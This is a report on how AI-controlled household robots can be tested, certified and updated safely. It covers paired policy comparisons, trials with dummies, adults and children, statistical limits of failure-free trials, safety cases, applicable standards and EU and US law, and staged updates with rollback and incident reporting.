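A central server assigns an evaluator two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator then sets up any scene and writes any instruction, runs one policy, puts everything back and runs the other. They score each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and say which one they preferred and why.

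The simplest way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that policy A beats policy B with probability

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two policies with equal scores each win half the time, and a policy that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to account for each task's difficulty, because a task that both policies always fail cannot be used to tell which is better.

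The researchers collected 612 paired comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also had all seven policies attempt all 612 tasks (4,284 attempts). The ranking from paired comparisons matched these full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, so varying the scenes was more useful than repeating them exactly. The paired ranking was already good after 100 comparisons.

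Evaluators often gave two policies the same score but preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. That preference is natural in a laboratory, but it could push a policy that slows down near people for safety to the bottom of the ranking. Even the top policy may be unsafe, because a ranking only shows how the policies compare with each other.

RoboArena also can't easily test one change at a time, as its creators acknowledge. Before a new policy reaches the evaluators, a trained person tries it, ready to intervene, mainly to protect the robot. A home version would also need this step to protect the family.

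### From dummies to ordinary households

Tests of a moving robot eventually have to include people. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* recommends starting in simulation, then using controlled setups, harmless substitutes, clear rules for stopping and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the robot. There appears to be no published procedure for moving an AI-controlled home robot from these tests into family homes, but a sensible order would be to test it with dummies, then with supervised adults, then in ordinary households.

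The maker can use dummies for tests it could never run on a person. It can roll a child-sized dummy into the path of an arm carrying a rubber knife, or fill a pan with coloured water instead of hot oil and measure how far the water spreads. The paper warns against presenting measurements of force, temperature or spillage as direct evidence of injury. A sensor in a dummy's head measures how hard the blow was, but doesn't show whether a real child would have had a concussion.

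A dummy is also a poor test of whether the robot recognises people. The robot may treat the dummy as a large toy and fail to stop, or it may stop because the dummy looks strange. The maker should use dummies to measure stopping distances and forces, and real adults to measure recognition.

Trials with adults should start with a robot without an arm, moving slowly, while a tester holds a stop button. Later trials can add the interruptions in the test plan, such as somebody reaching into the rack. The participants should include wheelchair users and older people, with extra protection for anyone who might fall. Most participants should be new to the robot, because the maker's engineers know where the arm will go and get out of its way without thinking.

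In ordinary households, the tester is no longer in the room, so the robot should begin with a short list of jobs and gain others only after working without a safety incident. A rule written in advance should stop the trial in every home after one injury or a run of near misses with the same cause. Companies may be tempted to begin with employees' homes, as 1X did with what it calls internal home testing. That makes faults easy to report, but an employee may find it hard to refuse, and the trial also involves the employee's partner, children and guests, who don't work for the company.

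### Testing near children

Testing near children is the hardest case. A young child can't understand the risk well enough to consent, and a parent who gives permission is accepting a risk that the child will bear. The child also gains almost nothing from the trial, while the company and its future customers gain a lot.

If the maker doesn't test the robot with children, the first children to meet it will be its customers' children, and nobody will be standing by with a stop button. Adults can't replace children in the trials, because they don't crawl under an open dishwasher door or grab a shiny fork out of a moving gripper.

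The maker can learn a lot without putting a child near a moving robot. It can place the robot in a playroom with its cameras on and its motors disconnected, and record each movement the robot would have made. This shows how often the robot fails to notice a child and how often it would have stopped for no reason. The maker can also record how children move around a kitchen, then have a dummy follow the same paths towards a working robot. Neither method shows how a child reacts to a moving robot, and both require parents to agree to the filming.

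A trial with a moving robot would be defensible only after all of this, and only if the robot is light and holds nothing harmful, a barrier separates it from the child, and a parent can end the session at any time. The session should also end if the child cries or walks away.

A maker could reduce the risk by selling the robot only to homes without children, but grandchildren and neighbours visit, so the robot would still have to notice a child and move its arm out of the way.

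## What evidence is enough to release a robot, and to update it?

Suppose a maker has run 300 trials of its home robot with dummies and adult volunteers, without a safety failure, and must now decide whether to sell it. The result is encouraging, but a robot that does 50 tasks a day would do 300 in less than a week.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If a robot fails on a share *p* of its tasks and the trials are independent, it completes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

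*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on a robot's failure rate is about 1%. At 50 tasks a day, a robot with that failure rate would fail about once every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. With fewer trials, the bound is higher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, puts it at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

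A single failure during testing greatly increases the number of trials needed. To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). The same method requires 299, 473 and 628 trials, respectively, to show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

A dangerous robot can also pass a safety test by luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) required each robot skill to succeed in at least 95 of 100 trials, with no safety aborts, such as for leaving the workspace. Twelve attempts to build a skill reached 95 successes, but five of them failed because of aborts. A skill that aborts in 1% of trials would pass the no-abort rule 37% of the time. If the developer could run the test three times and keep the best result, that chance would rise to about 75%, so the developer has to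 report failed tests too.

The researchers then ran 300 more trials for each of four skills that had been close to the pass mark. All four succeeded 96 to 97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%. A buyer who saw only the success rates could not tell which skill was safest.

A release rule should also state the number of trials. *ROBOGATE* (2026) passes a policy only if it meets five thresholds at once, including successful grasps in at least 92% of attempts, drops in at most 3% and no collisions. But a policy is much more likely to have no collisions in 20 trials than in 2,000, so "no collisions" means little without the number of trials.

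A failure rate of 1% might be acceptable for dropped spoons but not for burns. To show that a robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one task in a million, a maker would need about 3 million trials without a serious injury, which would take one robot about 164 years at 50 tasks a day. Even at a rate of one in a million, 10,000 robots working at that pace would cause about 180 serious injuries a year. A maker can't prove a rate that low by trials before release, so it also needs other kinds of evidence.

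### Why ten homes count for less

The 1% bound assumes the trials are independent. Thirty trials in each of ten homes would not be, because trials in the same home share the same lighting, furniture and people. If a robot doesn't mistake a glass door for an open doorway in one trial, the maker learns little from seeing it get the same door right the next day.

Statisticians describe this with a within-home correlation, ρ. At 0, two trials in the same home are no more alike than two trials in different homes. At 1, every trial in a home has the same result. The design effect, which *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) traces to the statistician Kish, measures how much information the maker loses. For *m* trials per home, it is

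*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 30 trials per home and a correlation of 0.2, *D* is 6.8, so the 300 trials provide about as much information as 300/6.8 ≈ 44 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 7%, or more than three failures a day.

Keeping the robot in the same homes for longer barely helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which applies the same formula to people's ratings of AI models, shows that a single group can provide no more information than 1/ρ independent ratings, where ρ is the correlation within the group. With a correlation of 0.2, one home never provides more information than five independent trials, even if the robot works there for a year. The table shows what the maker would need to match 300 independent trials.

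| Trials per home | Homes | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 108 | 540 |
| 30 | 68 | 2,040 |

Fewer than 60 homes would not be enough, however many trials were run. Five trials per home seems a reasonable compromise, since getting access to a home probably costs more than running a few extra trials there.

If a hazard depends entirely on the home, only the number of homes tested matters. Finding no hazard in ten homes is still consistent with it existing in up to 26% of homes. With three homes, the number in Physical Intelligence's π0.5 trials, the limit rises to 63%.

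These figures assume that every home has the same number of trials and the same correlation, that the tester notices every failure, and that nobody changes the software during the test. Combining the design effect with the 3/*n* rule is an approximation, because the design effect describes the precision of an average. The maker has to estimate ρ from something other than the clean trials, such as near misses, because a test without failures shows no differences between homes.

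The most doubtful assumption is that the test homes resemble the buyers' homes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines its confidence intervals for test environments sampled independently from the population of environments where the robot will be used. A maker that tests in its engineers' flats hasn't sampled from buyers' homes, and no formula can correct for that.

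Trials can also depend on each other within a single session. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory doesn't reset between jobs, so one misplaced part can spoil the next job. A home robot that clears a table and then loads the dishwasher has the same problem. The paper recommends treating whole runs rather than jobs as the unit of measurement, and warns that the usual corrections for dependence are unreliable when there are few runs.

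Simulation can replace some real trials, but not many. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes a method that corrects simulated results with matching real ones. The method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the simulated and real results agree closely, but doesn't reduce it when they are unrelated.

### A safety case for cold objects and empty rooms

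A safety case is a written argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and conditions of use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also includes defeaters, which are facts that would undo a claim. Listing them encourages the maker to look for reasons the claim might be wrong.

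A narrow claim is easier to support. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) suggests that a safety case for a nuclear robot should limit its claims to the autonomous parts, rely on proven technology elsewhere and specify how the robot handles failures without human help. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* adds that a claim about a home robot should name who may change or bypass a protection.

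Suppose the maker starts with a wheeled robot that tidies toys, clothes and books, and handles only cold objects in empty rooms. A short safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.1 will not seriously injure anyone while it tidies, or through where it leaves things |
| Conditions of use | One closed room at a time, with a sensor on every door and no medicines, blades or drinks in the room |
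| Evidence about people | A separate sensor stopped the arm in time when adults or crawling dummies entered, in all 300 trials, each in a different home |
| Evidence about heat | A sensor in the gripper blocked every attempt to lift an object above 40 °C, in 300 trials |
| Evidence about stopping | The robot stayed upright and kept hold of its heaviest permitted object in 300 sudden stops |
| Evidence about afterwards | In photos of 300 tidied rooms, nothing lay on the floor where someone might trip |
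| Assumptions | Nobody is in the room at the start, and both sensors are working |
| Defeaters | A child asleep under a blanket, hot tea in a flask that is cool outside, a door that somebody has propped open |
| Who may change it | Only the maker, after reviewing the whole case |

Separate sensors detect people and hot objects. The safety case can be this short because it doesn't depend on the planner to do either. The maker would need evidence about the planner itself if it wanted to let the robot carry tea past a child.

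The maker needs to answer each defeater. It can have the robot refuse closed containers, which deals with the flask, and keep the arm switched off while any door is open. The sleeping child is harder to deal with, because an adult could confirm that the room is empty but might do so without looking.

After 300 entries without a late stop, the arm could still stop too late in up to 1% of cases. If people walk in on the robot 200 times a year, that could mean two late stops a year in one home. The maker should therefore also provide evidence that the arm is too light and slow to cause a serious injury when it stops late.

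An unfinished safety case can still support limited decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* gives the example of a case for an AI coding agent that justifies only funding more work, not deploying the agent. A robot maker could use a partial case to justify supervised trials in a few homes, as long as nobody treats it as permission to sell the robot.

### Which standards and laws apply?

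A robot with a safety case must still meet product rules, and meeting them doesn't prove that it will cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Sárosi's review found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology. The table shows the state of the rules and standards in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Covers a home robot? | Covers its AI planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Revision in its final stage | Yes, if it is a personal-care robot | As part of the robot |
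| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | No, industrial robots only | No |
| UL 3300 | Used in North America | Yes, for service robots | Unclear |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, if it counts as machinery | As part of the robot, with specific AI rules due by August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly through the Machinery Regulation | If its failure could endanger people and the robot needs outside assessment |

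ISO 13482 covers the hazards that personal-care robots pose to people and, where relevant, to pets and property. It also covers uses the maker could reasonably foresee, so a maker whose manual says "adults only" must still consider a visiting grandchild. ISO says the new edition covers service robots in both personal and commercial use. It sets requirements for physical contact with people and adds information on how reliable safety controls must be.

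ISO listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its notice *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the edition may be out already or close to publication. ISO's summary doesn't mention AI. If a maker relies on a planner to stop the robot for people, the requirements for reliable safety controls would presumably apply to the planner, and they would be hard to meet with a VLM. It would be easier to use a simple sensor to stop the robot.

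Safety standards only partly cover legged robots. ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need power to stay balanced, but only in industrial environments. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. They are keeping its scope separate from ISO 13482's. A maker of two-legged home robots could use the rules on falling in ISO 25785-1, but couldn't claim that the robot complies with that standard.

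Another planned standard, ISO 25874, could eventually fill part of the gap, but it was still a working draft in April 2026. It covers requirements common to industrial and service robots, and ISO (2026) recognises in its scope that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

Intertek describes UL 3300 as a North American requirement for service robots, and says its webinar covers AI as one of the influences on safety. A buyer who sees UL 3300 on a robot's box should still ask whether the tests included the planner and, if so, which version of it was tested.

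### What changes in Europe in January 2027

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, is partly intended to deal with risks from robots and AI, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Machines that reach the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old directive instead, so two identical robots could come under different rules depending on when they arrive. The EU did not change the regulation's start date when it revised its AI rules in the summer, according to a note on the Northern Ireland Assembly website.

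That revision, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It delays the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempts machinery from meeting those requirements directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023 1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains that manufacturers should then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

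Europe may have a new machinery law without the detailed AI requirements for up to 18 months, but makers must still assess the risks during that time. In May 2026, before the final text was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers to use current technical standards and take account of the latest science to reduce their risk of liability. A maker that ignored published evidence that VLMs can miss contextual hazards could have trouble defending its risk assessment.

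Whether the AI requirements will apply to a planner depends partly on what happens if it fails. Under the revised AI Act, software that a maker uses only for convenience or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that can send an arm carrying hot oil towards a child would probably count as a safety component, even if the maker advertises it as a convenience. The planner is high-risk only if the robot also needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

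Google DeepMind doesn't allow safety-critical uses of its planner, ER 2, so a robot maker that relied on it to keep people safe would violate its terms. But European law might treat ER 2 as a safety component because of what it controls. The safest solution is to limit the robot so that a mistake by ER 2 can't seriously hurt anyone.

### What an injured person could claim in the United States

The United States has no coherent set of regulations for humanoids in homes, according to a lawyer's article on Mondaq. Much of the pressure on makers therefore comes from the threat of lawsuits. An injured person can argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the particular robot had a manufacturing fault such as a bad sensor, or that the maker failed to give adequate warnings.

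The article argues that a design-defect claim becomes difficult when a robot keeps learning after sale, because it is unclear which design the court should judge. The difficulty depends on how the robot learns. If it only adds to its memory, the maker can identify the model version and keep a copy of the memory. If it retrains itself in the home, each robot gradually becomes a different design.

Failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring, for example if the maker knew its robot often confused children with adults. But a warning doesn't excuse a hazard the maker could easily have removed.

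It may also be hard to determine who is responsible. The robot's manufacturer, the developer of its AI model, the company that combined the parts and an owner who gave an unclear order could all blame one another. An injured person would need the robot's sensor data, its decision logs and the exact model version that was running. The article's predictions, which are not settled law, include intense fights over that data in the first serious case.

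The maker's insurance may not help either, because a standard policy probably wasn't written for a product that changes its behaviour after sale. The article recommends keeping thorough safety testing records. A safety case could serve as such a record, but a jury would also see from it which hazards the maker knew about and left in place.

### What to test again after a change

Test results apply only to the version of the robot that was tested. According to *Physical AI*, even changing how often a policy issues commands, or how many earlier images it receives, makes it a different system for testing purposes. After each change, the maker has to work out which evidence is affected, but it doesn't have to repeat every test.

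| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | Noticing hazards, taking precautions and handling requests | Hazard, planning and permission tests |
| New policy for the arms | Contact, drops and stopping | Trials with dummies and loads |
| New kind of object | Stopping and putting down safely | Sudden stops while holding it |
| New memory or setting | Where the robot puts things and whom it obeys | How the robot uses wrong or outdated memories |
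| Retraining in the home | Possibly everything | The full release test |
| New user | Conditions of use, permissions and settings | A short check in the home |

Some safeguards depend on the model they monitor, so the maker has to recalibrate them after updating the model, even if the safeguards themselves haven't changed. A failure detector like SAFE uses the policy's internal numbers, which may mean something different after an update. A planner's cut-off for asking for help is also calibrated to the old model, so if the new model is more confident, the planner could ask too rarely.

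A new object can also invalidate an old stopping test. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots* describes a robot arm that stopped in 0.73 seconds while carrying water, but its controller didn't account for the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller did account for it, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. If an update lets the tidying robot carry drinks, it may need more time to stop, and would then have to react to people from farther away.

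Learning that changes only the robot's memory is easier to control, because the maker can test the rules for using memory without visiting every home. For example, the maker can plant a false entry, such as "pills go on the low shelf", and check whether the robot follows it in a home with a toddler. Memory should never be able to raise a speed limit or remove a restriction. An update also shouldn't accidentally erase a restriction, such as a note that a cloth still has bleach on it.

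Retraining in the home is much harder to justify. If 10,000 robots each retrain themselves once, the result is 10,000 untested versions, and testing each one 300 times would take 3 million trials. It is far more practical to collect examples from families who agree, retrain one model centrally and test it before sending it out.

Adding a new user can invalidate the safety case even though the software stays the same. A robot approved for a home without small children is outside its conditions of use once a baby arrives or a small grandchild moves in. When an owner adds someone, the robot can ask whether the person is a child, uses a wheelchair or is at risk of falling, and stay in its most restricted mode until an adult has answered. These checks also have to cover people who never get an account, including most babies.

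### How many trials show that an update is worse?

The maker also has to check that the new version isn't more dangerous than the old one. A few trials can't show this. *Physical AI* notes that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be due to chance. *RoboLab* calculates that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences below 10 points.

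Detecting an increase in rare failures takes many trials. If an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the maker would need about 2,300 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A test designed to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough can reduce that number. *Physical AI* describes one that used up to 32% fewer trials to compare policies, though the reduction would depend on the size of the difference between them.

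Small losses can also build up over several updates. ROBOGATE allows a new policy to miss up to 1.2 times as many grasps as the baseline. If the maker always used the previous version as the baseline, five updates could each pass while the miss rate rose to nearly 2.5 times its original level. The maker should also compare every update with the version in the original safety case.

### Frozen models, staged updates and rollback

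The simplest way to keep test evidence valid is to freeze the model, so that a family's robot still runs next year what the maker tested. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* freezes individual skills after testing them. Freezing is probably the best default for a robot with a narrow list of jobs.

Freezing the robot's software doesn't stop the household from changing, though, and it leaves known faults in place. If the maker discovers that its robot doesn't notice people in wheelchairs, keeping the tested version would be the dangerous choice. A maker that uses a cloud planner may not control when the planner changes, so it should have the supplier provide a version that stays the same and give notice before withdrawing it.

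When a change is necessary, the maker can release it in stages. It can first run the new planner alongside the old one, with only the old one controlling the robot, and look at the cases where they disagree. It can then send the update to, say, 100 households that have agreed to go first.

In two weeks at 50 tasks a day, those robots would complete 70,000 tasks. If all succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.004%. But with a within-home correlation of 0.2, the tasks are equivalent to only about 500 independent trials, which raises the bound to 0.6%. Rare accidents may be less correlated within homes, so 0.6% could be too pessimistic. Adding new homes is still more informative than running the robots longer in the first 100. If a fault affects 1% of homes, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 has it, but almost no chance that none of 1,000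 does.

A release stage with no recorded incidents is also weak evidence of safety if the robots can't detect their own failures. A robot that doesn't detect a child won't record a near miss with that child. The maker needs another source of information, such as a separate distance sensor or a random sample of recordings that families have agreed to share.

If an update goes wrong, rollback restores the previous version. Rollback is quick, but the robot has to finish or safely abandon its current task first, because it could drop a pan if it restarted while holding one. Rollback can't undo what the robot has already done. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots* points out that the physical world has no simple reset, so tablets that the faulty version put within a toddler's reach will still be there after the rollback. The maker has to warn families and tell them what to check. It also has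 to make sure the old version can use memories the new one created, and that going back doesn't restore a worse fault.

An update may also change which legal requirements a robot must meet. Under the revised AI Act, most high-risk systems that were on the market before the new requirements start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A major new planner could therefore bring an older system under the new requirements. The Commission's requirements for machinery may treat updates differently. If a rule made every safety fix expensive, makers might leave old faults unfixed.

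### What an incident report should contain

Staged updates and rollback work only if the maker hears about problems quickly. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until those requirements apply, a maker can promise the same measures in its safety case.

A useful incident report would include the versions of the planner and policy, the relevant memories and settings, and the sensor data from shortly before and after the incident. It should state whether the robot or a remote operator was in control, because the public record on the girl kicked in Xiangyang was unclear on that point. To protect guests' privacy, the robot should store video locally and send only what the investigation needs.

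The maker should also publish how many hours its robots work near people, so that others can calculate an injury rate. Its reports should include near misses, which will be much more common than injuries. If three robots swing an arm too close to a child after an update, the maker can pause the update before a robot hits somebody.
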